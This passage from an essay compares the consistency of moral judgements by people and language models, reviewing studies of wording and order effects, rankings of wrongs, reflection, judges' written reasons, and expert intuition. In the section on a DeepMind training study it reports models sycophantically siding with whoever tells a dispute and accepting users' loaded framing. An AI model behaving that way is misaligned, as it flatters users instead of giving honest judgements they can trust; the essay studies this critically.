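
The decisiveness score is also hard to interpret because Libert and colleagues average the rates for the five wordings before applying the formula. Suppose a model always takes the action under three wordings and never under the other two. Anyone who knew the wording could predict its choice perfectly, but its average rate is 0.6, so it scores only 0.04 for decisiveness. The model is therefore penalised twice for being sensitive to wording. In the privacy dilemma, six of the nine models scored below 0.20, which Libert and colleagues describe as producing opposite verdicts on the same prompt about half the time, but some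 of those models may have been quite predictable on any one prompt.

Random variation also depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how often a model picks a less likely word. Libert and colleagues varied it in a separate test, using an existing scenario about insider trading and a set of models that included some older ones. DeepSeek V3.1 broke the rules in 5% of runs at the lowest temperature and in 53% at a moderate one. Three other models, including GPT-5, never did so at any temperature. So language models can give very stable verdicts on some questions. Dilemmas designed to be close calls will tend to make the models look less stable than they usually are, and trolley cases may do the same for people.

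Libert and colleagues tested three dilemmas, and the same model could score close to 1 on one of them and 0.2 on another. The safer conclusion is that good behaviour in one job, under one wording, is weak evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere. The results don't justify their stronger suggestion that such agents are not currently the kind of thing people could align with human values.

### Whether models rank moral wrongs

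Verdicts can also conflict across different questions. Suppose the governor thinks that breaking a promise is worse than an insult, an insult is worse than petty theft, and petty theft is worse than breaking a promise. At least one of these verdicts must be wrong if "worse than" is transitive, meaning that if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C. Most philosophers accept that it is transitive, though a few, notably Larry Temkin, have questioned this.

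*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) looked for cycles like this in five models. The researchers wrote one-sentence descriptions of seven kinds of wrong: physical harm, emotional harm, unfairness, disloyalty, disrespect for authority, restriction of freedom, and violation of something sacred. For each of the 21 possible pairs, the models had to say which wrong was worse. The researchers used six sets of descriptions, from severe to mild, and presented each pair in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model, or 60 in total.

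They did not need to ask each question many times. Before a language model writes a word, it assigns a probability to every word or symbol that could come next, and Wasson and colleagues read off the probabilities of "1" and "2" directly. They then compared each set of 21 probabilities with three standards:

| Standard | What it requires | Sets that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Single ranking, weakly followed | One ranking exists such that the model picks the higher-ranked wrong at least 50% of the time in every pair | 36 of 60 |
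| Single ranking, decisively followed | The same, but at least 90% of the time | 8 of 60 |
| Mixture of rankings | The model could be choosing at random from several rankings, each of them consistent | 13 of 60 |

A mixture of rankings might suit a model that has to serve people with different moral views. But if the model always says that A is worse than B and that B is worse than C, every ranking in the mixture must rank A as worse than C, so the model must always say that too. A model that said so only half the time would fail this standard, though it could still meet the weak one.

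Wasson and colleagues conclude that the models often had no clear ranking. Still, the 36 sets show that the models' choices had a good deal of structure. There are 5,040 ways to rank seven wrongs and more than two million ways to answer the 21 questions, so somebody who tossed a coin for each pair would produce a consistent ranking only about once in 400 attempts.

Some of that structure may have nothing to do with morality. Suppose a model always picks the first wrong in a pair as the worse one. If every pair followed the order of a fixed list, its answers would form a perfect ranking, and swapping the two wrongs in every pair would reverse that ranking. Something similar seems to have happened with Grok, xAI's model. In one set, physical harm ranked first and disloyalty last. When Wasson and colleagues swapped the order within each pair, physical harm fell to sixth place and disloyalty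 rose to third.

Reversing the order of a set changed the ranking, or the cycles that prevented one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. This is a strict test, because it counts a change even if only two wrongs that the model judges almost equally bad switch places in the ranking. GPT-5.2 gave the same result in both orders for three of its six sets of descriptions, DeepSeek's model for one, and the other three models for none.

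When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 probabilities for every pair, four of the five models now had a consistent ranking. All four put physical harm first and disloyalty last, as most people do. For at least three of these four models, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets. Wasson and colleagues call the result an artefact of averaging.

That is right if someone uses the average to predict a single decision, but if a model favours whichever wrong it reads first, averaging over both orders removes that bias and may reveal a weak preference underneath. Physical harm came first or second in 28 of the 36 separate rankings, so its place at the top of the average is at least partly real. But people had rated the examples of physical harm as more severe than the examples of disloyalty in every set, so the models may have been picking the worse example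 rather than expressing a view about moral principles.

All five models answered without reasoning first, because Wasson and colleagues could read the probabilities only before a model had written anything. The results therefore apply to something like a model's immediate reaction.

### Comparing people with models

The 99-point shift for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Demaree-Cotton's average of 20 measure different things, so they do not show that people are five times as steady. Demaree-Cotton's figure compares groups of people. If 20% of a group reverse their verdicts, those people have changed completely and the rest have not changed at all. The model's figure comes from one system that answered the same question many times, and it is the most extreme of many results. A fair comparison would set the 99 points against one person's worst reversal, which could easily be 100 points, or the average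 of 20 against the average shift across many models and dilemmas.

Rankings are also difficult to compare between people and models. Earlier research by Michel Regenwetter and colleagues found that people's moral choices are usually transitive, but researchers have to estimate the probabilities behind people's answers and normally make some allowance for chance. Wasson and colleagues read the models' exact probabilities and needed no such allowance, so a model that leaned 51% the wrong way on one pair could fail. They say it is still unsettled whether order and wording affect models more than people.

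Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder compared people and models more directly in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025) by giving them the same dilemmas. Both tended to prefer doing nothing to causing harm by acting, but the models did so more strongly. Cheung and colleagues also varied the question so that "yes" sometimes meant acting and sometimes not acting. Unlike people, most of the models leaned towards answering "no" either way, so their advice could reverse with the form of the question. The same biases appeared with everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts.

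This is good evidence that those models were less stable than people in one respect, though all of them date from 2025 or earlier. Cheung and colleagues compared versions of models with and without the additional training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that this training probably caused both biases. Developers might be able to correct the tendency to say "no" by changing the training. The corrected model would give the same advice however somebody phrased the question, but it might still prefer doing nothing when it ought to act.

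## Experiments that make people or models reason before judging

If the governor's verdicts depend on who speaks first, the obvious remedy is to make him think harder or write down his reasons before he rules. If people then come to think better of his court, he may be contradicting himself less often, writing more convincing opinions, or deciding more cases correctly. The colony wanted more correct decisions, but any of these improvements can happen without the others. For example, he could avoid contradicting himself by always ruling for the master, and lessons in rhetoric could make his opinions more convincing whichever way he rules.

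Experiments on reasoning usually measure only one of these effects, and it is easy to mistake it for another.

### Order effects among philosophers

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested whether practice at moral reasoning makes verdicts steadier by giving moral cases in varying order to professional philosophers and two comparison groups. Some cases contrasted harming someone with failing to help, and others contrasted a drunk driver who kills somebody with one who gets home safely. The order affected all the groups' verdicts about equally. It also affected which general principles the philosophers accepted afterwards. The principle of double effect was endorsed by 62% of them after one order and 46% after the other.

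Three years later, in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested philosophers under conditions meant to help them do better. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant rated the act in two versions of the trolley problem from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). In one version someone flips a switch, and in the other someone pushes a man into the trolley's path or drops him through a trapdoor.

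The researchers told half the participants to reflect by considering arguments for and against their first reaction, and how they would respond if the case were different or described differently. These participants then had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. This roughly doubled the time people took, from a median of 49 seconds to 98 on the first case.

| Pair of cases | Same rating for both, switch first | Same rating for both, switch second |
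|---|---|---|
| Switch and pushing | 24% | 45% |
| Switch and trapdoor | 46% | 70% |

The average rating for the switch was 3.2 when people judged it first and 4.2 when they judged it second, whereas the rating for pushing changed by only 0.3. People seem to have had firm views about pushing and adjusted their view of the switch to fit.

Philosophers were no less affected than the other academics, and people who reflected were no less affected than people who did not. The study was large enough that it would very probably have detected even a small benefit. Philosophers who specialised in ethics showed a bigger shift (26% to 56%) than the other philosophers (42% to 52%), but this comparison included only 99 specialists and the difference could be due to chance.

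The participants also judged versions of the disease problem. Among the philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the description mentioned deaths, and 32% did when it mentioned lives saved. Among the other academics, 83% and 43% did. Reflection made no detectable difference either, although the instructions had practically told people what to look out for.

These figures also help answer the objection that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200 people will be saved". The wording influenced people less in the second problem, after they had answered a similar problem with the opposite description. If that reading explained the effect, the wording should have influenced them as much in the second problem as in the first.

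People who reflected judged both pushing and the trapdoor somewhat more harshly, and fewer of them gave the two cases in a pair the same rating (39%, compared with 54%). So they did use the 15 seconds to think, but their verdicts were just as easy to sway.

A minute or two of reflection during an online survey is a weak test of what philosophers do over years of writing and arguing. Schwitzgebel and Cushman implicitly concede this when they doubt that Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote some of the best-known papers on the trolley problem, would change her verdicts depending on the order of the cases. They also did not replicate their earlier finding that order affects endorsement of the principle of double effect, which 59% of philosophers endorsed after seeing the cases in one order and 62% after seeing them in the other. The order effect on judgements about particular cases looks more solid.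 *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, reports that others have since confirmed it.

### Reflection and killing one to save many

Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene (2012) asked how reflection changes people's moral judgements. Greene theorises that people reflexively recoil from killing, and that reflection makes them more utilitarian, meaning more willing to do whatever produces the best outcome overall.

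To make people reflective, the researchers gave them three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people want to say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs five. Someone who catches this mistake might also distrust their first reaction to a moral dilemma. Participants solved the puzzles either before or after judging three dilemmas. In one, a submarine captain can save his crew only by shooting an injured man who is going to die anyway.

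In *Replication of Experiment 1 by Paxton, Unger, and Greene (2012, Cognitive Science)*, Pereira (2024) reports the results of the original experiment and several attempts to repeat it. Participants rated how acceptable a killing was on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Study | Puzzles first | Dilemmas first | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012) | 3.77 | 3.25 | Barely (p = 0.05) |
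| Attie and Knobe (2017) | 3.19 | 2.99 | No |
| Fereday (2019) | 3.54 | 3.66 | No |

The original comparison involved only about 92 people, after the researchers excluded 39% of their participants. A correlation further supported the effect: people who solved more of the puzzles before the dilemmas were also more willing to accept the killing (0.39). This correlation was only 0.08 in Attie and Knobe's study and 0.14 in Fereday's. Paxton and colleagues reported the effect again in 2014, with a different dilemma. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists two attempts, which probably overlap with those in the table, and classes both as failures.

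Attie and Knobe tested about 300 participants and found a difference of about 0.13 standard deviations, compared with 0.43 in the original study. With a sample of that size, the result doesn't rule out a small effect, but it makes one as large as the original unlikely.

In a second experiment, Paxton and colleagues used a story about consensual sex between adult siblings, much like Julie and Mark's. Participants read either a strong or a weak argument defending what the siblings did. The strong argument persuaded people more than the weak one, but only if they had extra time to think about it. This suggests that people who have time to think respond to an argument's quality, not just to its presence.

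The original finding has not replicated well. *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022), which has the same title as the original paper, repeated the experiment with two samples of Czech students (347 and 717), who had either no time or two minutes to think. In the smaller sample, neither the strength of the argument nor the time to think made any difference. In the larger sample, the strong argument worked very slightly better, but its advantage was just as large for students who had no time to think.

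Kara-Yakoubian (2025) describes a study in which thinking about the reasons for their choices made people more sensitive to moral norms, such as a rule against killing, but no more sensitive to consequences. The result is more consistent with the harsher judgements of pushing by Schwitzgebel and Cushman's reflective participants than with Greene's theory.

Even a solid effect in either direction would show only that reflection changes verdicts. Judging whether the change is an improvement requires a moral theory. If utilitarians are right about the submarine case, the puzzles would have made people's verdicts better, but if Kant is right, they would have made them worse.

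### Listing reasons for a preference

One way to avoid this difficulty is to study judgements for which there are experts. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) asked 49 college students to taste and rate five strawberry jams. According to *Thinking Too Much Impairs Decision-Making*, JoVE's teaching guide to the experiment, the magazine Consumer Reports had ranked 45 brands using seven trained tasters, and the researchers bought those ranked 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th.

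Some of the students first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam. The others wrote about why they had chosen their college major. Everyone then rated the jams from 1 to 9, anonymously and for a different experimenter. The students who had analysed their reasons agreed less with the experts than the others did.

Wilson and Schooler found something similar with 243 students choosing college courses. Some of the students analysed their reasons, and others rated every feature of every course. Both groups' preferences moved away from expert opinion. Wilson and Schooler suggest that people who look for reasons notice whatever is easy to put into words and give it too much weight. A student might write that a jam is lumpy and mark it down, although the lumps had not bothered him while he was eating it. Rating every feature causes a different problem by making the alternatives seem more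 alike.

Mansfield's advice looks wise in this light. The governor might correctly find for the servant because of something in the way the master answers. If he then has to list his reasons, he may think only of her confused dates and the master's tidy ledger, and change his verdict.

But there are several reasons to be careful about carrying the result over from jam to morality:

- A student who prefers the 24th jam to the 1st has made no mistake, since he is the one who has to eat it. Disagreeing with the experts is evidence of error only if the students were trying to judge quality. A governor who rules for the wrong party has made a mistake whatever he prefers.
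- Nobody can fully describe how a jam tastes, so a written list was bound to leave out most of what mattered. The facts that decide a wage dispute, such as a promise and a missing payment, are easy to state. The result is more worrying for the part of judging that depends on tone and manner.
- The students explained their own feelings. A judge who writes an opinion explains something about the case, and the effort may send him back to the evidence.

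The experts were also trained to analyse what they tasted, so their rankings can hardly show that analysis in general makes people worse at judging taste, though they fit the idea that unpractised analysis does.

### Judges who write before they decide

In *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, Zhuang Liu (2018) gave serving judges in China a case to decide. Some of them also saw material designed to make them dislike the defendant. Some had to write down their reasons before deciding, while others decided straight away. The judges who wrote first were significantly less influenced by their dislike.

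Two further studies help explain why. In one, a compulsory period of deliberation without writing reduced the bias about as much, so the benefit may come from the delay and the thinking it allows rather than from putting reasons into words. In the other, those judging delegated the writing, and their bias became stronger. The governor who detests the master should therefore write his own reasons, because if someone else finds the arguments, he never has to discover that there aren't any.

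It also matters when the reasons are written. Liu's judges wrote theirs before deciding, when the reasons could still change the verdict, unlike a governor who rules first and explains himself afterwards. In *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, Liu and Li (2019) again found that irrelevant factors could sway serving Chinese judges, who then used a range of legal techniques to justify their biased decisions. Requiring a written opinion therefore doesn't guarantee an unbiased decision, because a biased judge can usually write one.

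I​t is unclear why deliberation helped Liu's judges when reflection did not help Schwitzgebel and Cushman's philosophers. Perhaps the judges could tell that they disliked the defendant and knew that this was no ground for a ruling, while the philosophers didn't notice that the order of the trolley cases was influencing them and so didn't know to correct for it. If so, deliberation will remove only the biases that people can notice.

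Liu's experiment is better evidence about accuracy than the studies of trolleys or submarines, because dislike of a defendant clearly should not decide a case. But it measures the removal of one bias, not the share of correct decisions. In *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, Katz and Zamir (2025) point out that people expect written reasons to make judges follow legal rules more strictly, and that earlier studies of bias had not examined this. Stricter adherence should lead to better decisions where the law is just, but it can lead to worse ones where the law is unjust. For example, a judge in Huckleberry Finn's Missouri who had to justify every ruling by statute would have sent Jim back to slavery.

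### Training a model to argue well

Researchers can reward a language model thousands of times for arguing better and see how its verdicts change, which they cannot do with a judge. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) did this at Google DeepMind in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, using a small version of Google's Gemma 4 that they call the 4B model. They hoped that a model that argued well would also judge well.

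The training worked as follows:

1. **Collecting dilemmas.** A larger Gemma model searched four novels (*Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*) for conflicts between two duties. A logic program then checked that a person could fulfil either duty but not both, so that the model could not escape with a compromise. Of 185 dilemmas, 156 passed.
2. **Assigning a theory.** The researchers paired each dilemma with five ethical theories, among them Kant's and utilitarianism. This made 780 tasks, each of which asked the model to resolve a dilemma strictly according to one theory.
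3. **Writing answers.** The small model wrote eight answers to each task. Each consisted of a chain of thought, which the researchers call thinking, and then a visible answer.
4. **Judging them.** The same model compared every possible pair of its eight answers. There are 28 pairs, and it judged each one in both orders, which makes 56 comparisons. It had to consider 15 aspects of a good argument, such as whether the premises support the conclusion and whether the answer deals with likely objections, and then name an overall winner. If the winner changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie.
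5. **Scoring them.** A formula turned the wins and ties into a strength *s* for each answer. It assumes that answer *i* beats answer *j* with probability e^*sᵢ* / (e^*sᵢ* + ν e^*sⱼ*), where ν is greater than 1 to leave room for ties. If ν were 1.5, for example, two equally strong answers would each win 40% of the time and tie the other 20%.
6. **Comparing the scores.** The researchers subtracted a penalty from answers that were long for their group, and then subtracted the average score of the other seven answers. An answer that scored 1.0 when the others averaged 0.3 would end up with 0.7.
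7. **Adjusting the model.** The training made the model more likely to write answers like those that ended up above zero, and less likely to write answers like those below. It applied this pressure only to the visible answers and not to the thinking.
8. **Repeating.** The adjusted model wrote and judged the next set of answers. It went through all the dilemmas twice.

When two answers reach opposite verdicts, for example on whether a man may steal bread for a starving child, this loop rewards the better argued one, whether or not its verdict is correct.

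The loop also depends on whether the model can recognise a good argument. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tested this on 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had written and other people had rated. They showed the model each pair in both orders, and in a third of the pairs it did not prefer the same argument both times. In the rest, it agreed with the human raters 78.5% of the time, rising to 93.3% where the raters had a very strong preference and falling to 55% where they had hardly any.

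### What the training changed

The model's style changed a good deal. Under all five theories, it used "must" and "should" more and "because" and "although" less. Its visible answers grew from about 780 words to 1,078, while its thinking shrank from 392 to 265.

The researchers then tested the trained model on material from outside the training. They also tested the untrained model after showing it four worked examples of the behaviour they wanted.

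| Measure | Before training | After training | Untrained, with four chosen examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed its verdict on an ambiguous dilemma when the options changed places | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Gave hedged or indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| Sided with the narrator whichever party told the story | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
| Accepted the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
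| Chose the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | Not compared |

The training more than halved the reversals on 680 dilemmas chosen for their ambiguity. If each dilemma had exactly one right answer, the minimum error rate implied by the reversals would have fallen from about 7% to about 3%. But in these dilemmas, both options may well be permissible.

A model can also become less accurate while reversing itself less often. Suppose a model judges 100 dilemmas in both orders. It is right both times on 60, wrong both times on 26, and reverses itself on 14, so 67% of its judgements are right. After training, it reverses itself on only six of those 14. It now gets two of the other eight right both times and six wrong both times, so its accuracy falls to 65%.

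Training hardly changed the model's sycophancy, which the researchers measured using people's posts about everyday disputes, each rewritten from the other party's side. In 44% of cases, the trained model still sided with whoever was telling the story. It would tell the master that he was in the right, then tell the servant that she was. If exactly one party to each dispute is in the right, these contradictions alone make at least 22% of the model's judgements wrong. Swapping the order of two options does not reveal this kind of contradiction, so someone who ran only that test would have thought the model much improved.

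A model accepts the user's framing when it takes for granted what the question assumes. For example, if a master asks how to get more work out of a lazy servant, the model might suggest a stricter timetable without questioning whether she is lazy or whether he has paid her. The trained model did this slightly more often. The model itself had judged which answers counted, which is a weakness, so the researchers had the larger Gemma model score them again. Gemma's scores also showed an increase, from 54.3% to 58.6%, but these rates were about ten times higher than those from the first scoring.

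De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts learns to reach them the quickest way, by accepting whatever premises the user supplies. They have not tested this explanation, but it is plausible, and a judge in a hurry might do the same.

The 3.1-point fall on fables is small but probably not due to chance (the margin of error runs from 1.5 to 4.8 points). The fables test only how well a reader interprets a story, so this is not a fall in the accuracy of moral judgement, although the researchers treat it as one. The study shows that training a model to argue well made it more consistent in one respect. It gives no sign that the model's judgements became more accurate, and it does not directly measure how many of its moral verdicts were right before or after training.

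It also doesn't show that the arguments became more convincing to people, since no person rated them. The model that judged them also changed during training, which made its verdicts on dilemmas more consistent but its judgements of arguments less consistent. By the end, it left 47.3% of all pairs unsettled, up from 33.5%, though it agreed with human raters as often as before on the pairs that it had settled both times.

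### Four examples instead of training

Giving the untrained model four well-chosen examples reduced reversals to 2.1%, further than training did. It also reduced sycophancy to 26.8%, which training had failed to do.

The examples also had serious drawbacks. The model accepted the user's framing in 29% of posts and called 32 of 587 easy dilemmas impossible to resolve, compared with five before it saw the examples. With four examples picked at random, it accepted the user's framing in 81.4% of posts and called 103 of the easy dilemmas impossible. Yet even the random examples reduced reversals on the ambiguous dilemmas to 4.3%, so a low rate of reversals is weak evidence of anything beyond apparent consistency.

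The study is narrow. The researchers trained one small model, once for each version of the method, on 156 dilemmas from four nineteenth-century Western novels. They didn't test an independent judge, so the change in style might come from rewarding good arguments in general or from letting a model grade its own work. Larger models may also respond differently. But the pattern recurred in two variations of the training, one of which used invented dilemmas instead of literary ones. Both resulting models were more sycophantic than the main one, by 3.7 and 4.6 points.

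### Verdicts with and without a chain of thought

The DeepMind model wrote out its thinking in every test, so the study offers only indirect evidence of what the thinking contributed. In the other variation, the training rewarded the thinking as well as the visible answer. The resulting model wrote an average of 462 words of thinking about the everyday disputes, compared with 343, and accepted the user's framing 5.8 points more often. It did better on the fables, though still worse than before training, and it did not think any longer about them.

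In the main version, each extra 100 words of thinking was associated with 48% higher odds of accepting the user's framing. The reasoning may have led the model to adopt the user's point of view, or complicated posts may just tend to involve both longer thinking and misleading premises. The untrained model showed no such association.

A direct comparison would give one model the same dilemmas with and without a chain of thought. Wasson and colleagues, who looked for consistent rankings of moral wrongs, could read a model's exact probabilities because it had not yet written anything. After a model has written several sentences in favour of one side, it will almost certainly decide for that side, but in another attempt it might have written in favour of the other. Probabilities read after a single chain of thought can therefore make a model look consistent when its verdicts vary between attempts,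 so the model has to write a new chain for each attempt.

The choice of cases matters just as much. On ambiguous dilemmas, comparing verdicts given with and without a chain of thought can show whether the reasoning makes them more consistent, but not whether it makes them more accurate. Asking people to rate the answers would mostly measure how persuasive the reasons were, which would unfairly favour a model that writes out its reasons over one that answers in a word. To measure accuracy, researchers would need to use disputes with agreed answers and score only the verdicts. They would also need to present each dispute from both sides, since a model can give equally good reasons for agreeing with either side, depending on whose account it is given.

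## Field studies of skilled judgement and the feedback behind it

Moral disputes rarely have answers that everyone accepts, so the best studies of unexplained skill come from work where mistakes become apparent. Firefighters learn whether a burning floor collapses, for example, and medical staff learn whether a sick baby has an infection. When researchers asked skilled people in these jobs how they made their judgements, many could not explain them.

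### Fire commanders

For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988), Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed 26 fire officers with an average of 23 years' experience. Each officer described a difficult incident from beginning to end. The interviewers then drew up a timeline and asked about every point where the officer could have acted differently. They looked first for rules and comparisons between options, and asked about other ways of deciding only when they found none.

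At 127 of the 156 decision points (81%), the officers recognised a familiar kind of situation and did what usually works in it. They compared options at 18 points and had to invent one at the other 11. They hardly ever thought they had made a decision.

One officer led his crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what looked like the main fire, at the back. The water had less effect than he expected. The house grew intensely hot and very quiet, and he ordered everyone out without knowing what was happening. Within a minute the floor collapsed, because the main fire was in the basement. He attributed his decision to a "sixth sense". Klein and colleagues think he was reacting to the way the heat, the quiet and the water's weak effect did not fit any fire he knew.

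The study is good evidence that experts can act on cues they cannot name, but weak evidence that they are usually right. The researchers studied how the officers decided, not whether they decided correctly, and some of the incidents included errors. The officers were also recalling memorable fires, and nobody counted how often an uneasy officer ordered a crew out and the floor did not collapse.

Recognition also depended on having seen something similar before. One fire, at an oil pumping station, took almost a week to contain and was unlike anything the local firefighters had faced. They compared or invented options at 12 of 22 decision points, while firefighters in the other incidents did so at 17 of 134.

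### Nurses and doctors

Nurses in neonatal intensive care can sometimes tell that a baby is developing a dangerous infection before blood tests show it. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes a 1993 study of these nurses by Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter. At first the nurses could not explain how they did it. The researchers took them through particular cases in detail and drew out a range of cues, some of which had never appeared in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings, which became the basis of a training course.

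*A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills* (Militello, 1995) used the same method with 19 nurses to study a bowel disease that kills 20% to 40% of the babies who get it. Textbooks listed the signs without separating early from late ones. The early signs, such as a slightly swollen belly, mean little on their own, and the nurses had learned which combinations to worry about. Militello asked about wrong hunches and missed cases as well as correct ones, but did not measure how often the nurses were right. She was surprised to find few differences between nurses with about ten years in intensive care and nurses with about two.

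Studies of family doctors compare hunches with outcomes. *Understanding the role of GPs' gut feelings in diagnosing cancer* (Friedemann Smith, Drew and colleagues, 2020) combined four studies in which doctors recorded whether they had a gut feeling about a patient. Some doctors in the wider research struggled to say what such a feeling was.

| | Patients | Later diagnosed with cancer |
|---|---|---|
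| Doctor had a gut feeling | 3,155 | 199 (6.3%) |
| Doctor had none | 14,265 | 249 (1.7%) |

Friedemann Smith and colleagues estimate that the odds of a cancer diagnosis were about four times as high when a doctor had a gut feeling about the patient. The feeling was therefore informative, but about 94% of the patients who prompted it were not diagnosed with cancer, and more than half of the cancers were in patients who had not prompted it. Experience seemed to help. In a Dutch study, 43% of the patients referred on a gut feeling by doctors with more than 15 years' experience had cancer, compared with 26% of those referred by less experienced doctors.

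Part of the fourfold difference may arise because doctors find more cancer when they investigate more patients. In one of the studies, they investigated about 90% of the patients who gave them a gut feeling and 31% of the others. The feeling may also just summarise symptoms the doctor could have listed, such as weight loss.

Turnbull, Lucas and colleagues (2018), in *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions*, were able to check this second possibility, using records of 8,394 children in England with coughs. The clinicians wrote down each child's symptoms and then whether they felt that something was wrong. Once the researchers had allowed for the symptoms and other factors, the feeling did not predict which children would get worse or go into hospital. It did predict who got antibiotics. (Only 78 children were admitted, so the study could have missed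 a small effect, and treatment may have kept some of the others well.)

Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues (2012) got a more favourable result in *Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children*, a study of 3,890 children in Belgium. According to *A systematic review of the organizational, environmental, professional and child and family factors*, doctors who acted on the feeling when a child seemed only mildly ill could have caught two of six missed serious infections, but would also have raised 44 false alarms. Most parents would probably accept that trade, but the feeling was much less reliable than the image of a nurse who simply knows would suggest.

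### When experience produces skill

Daniel Kahneman made his name by documenting the errors of intuitive judgement, and Gary Klein by studying its successes. They wrote their 2009 paper expecting to disagree and found that they mostly didn't. They accept the psychologist Herbert Simon's view that skilled intuition is nothing more than recognition, and they conclude that it develops only under two conditions:

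1. The surroundings must be regular enough to learn. There have to be cues that reliably go with what happens next, even if nobody can name them.
2. The person must have enough chance to learn those cues, through long practice with feedback that is quick and clear.

Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, report a broad consensus among researchers that expertise depends on conditions of this kind.

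A weather forecaster who predicts rain for tomorrow meets both conditions, because weather follows patterns and the forecaster finds out the next day whether the forecast was right. Someone who forecasts political events many years ahead meets neither, because history is too irregular and the answers come too late to learn from. Philip Tetlock found that experienced political experts made such forecasts no better than untrained people who read newspapers. The same person can also be skilled at one task and unskilled at a similar one. Weather forecasters, for instance, are worse at predicting hail than rain.

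Feedback can be misleading as well as late. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often had hunches about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and his hunches kept coming true because he was spreading the disease.

People also cannot rely on feeling sure. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt strongly that he knew who would do well. Reports from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

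Even skilled people may judge inconsistently. In a 1970 study, Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients from a personality test. He worked out how much weight each clinician seemed to give to each of the test's 11 scales, and turned those weights into a formula for each clinician, much as Mill's Scottish manufacturer wanted to do with the dyer's handfuls. On new patients, the formula was nearly always more accurate than the clinician it came from, because the clinicians applied their own unstated method inconsistently.

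This is not encouraging for Mansfield's governor. Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau that lists livestock judges among the occupations in which experienced people perform well, and court judges among those in which they perform poorly. A livestock judge can see the animal again later, but the governor seldom learns who was lying, and if he is reversed on appeal he learns only what a higher court thinks.

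### Whether moral life provides the right feedback

The philosopher Peter Railton is more hopeful about moral intuition. In *The Affective Dog and Its Rational Tale* (2014), whose title plays on Haidt's, he argues that feelings are part of a learning system rather than fixed reflexes. An animal or a person expects something to turn out well or badly, compares the expectation with what happens, and adjusts. Over years, a person builds up a detailed picture of how people behave and what tends to harm them. When someone imagines an act and feels uneasy, the unease may draw on all that experience, though they can report very little of it.

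Railton applies this to Julie and Mark. Unease about their affair could be a learned response to the risk that Stanley and colleagues pointed out, even in someone who can't put the risk into words.

Much of Railton's evidence concerns how people and animals learn about food, money and danger, and he needs the same kind of learning to work for right and wrong. Musschenga doubts a similar step. He accepts that intuitions about faces and emotions help with some moral decisions, but thinks they don't help with matters of life and death or with whether sex between siblings is wrong. Researchers also disagree about how much the system learns. *Sensitive to Reasons* (Cecchini 2022) describes Fiery Cushman's view that automatic moral responses come from trial and error and attach to kinds of action, while only reflection compares outcomes. On that view, a person who has learned that shoving people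 is bad will recoil from shoving even in the rare case where it would save lives.

Hanno Sauer describes a second kind of training in *Moral Judgments as Educated Intuitions* (2017). He argues that reasoning can shape later intuitions, because a conclusion that someone reaches repeatedly becomes automatic. Suppose a woman used to laugh at jokes about her cousin's stammer, then thought about how they must sound to him and made herself stop. The jokes now immediately strike her as cruel because of that earlier reasoning, though she may have forgotten it.

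But bad reasoning can train intuitions just as well. A boy in Huckleberry Finn's town who heard a careful defence of slavery every Sunday would also come to judge quickly and confidently, and he too might forget where his judgements came from.

Both accounts face the objection that most moral feedback is other people's approval. Children learn that something is wrong largely because adults scold them for it, and adults learn from praise, gossip and silence. People who learn this way become good at predicting what those around them will approve of. In a slaveholding town, a boy who returned a runaway would have had prompt, clear and repeated praise. He would meet both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions, but he would become skilled at predicting approval rather than at judging what is right.

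How serious this is depends on the judgement. Suppose Anna is about to make a joke about her friend Ben's divorce. She has seen his reactions hundreds of times, and if she hurts him, his face will probably show it at once. Kahneman and Klein say that a nurse recognises a gravely ill baby much as she would notice that a friend looks tired or angry. So Anna may well judge reliably whether the joke will hurt Ben, even if she can't say what cues she is relying on. The feedback is more than approval, because Ben's hurt would matter even if everyone else laughed.

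Anna's feedback is still incomplete. Ben may hide his feelings, especially if she is his employer. And a remark that hurts him may still be right, such as telling him that he drinks too much. If she learned only from his face, she would learn not to say such things.

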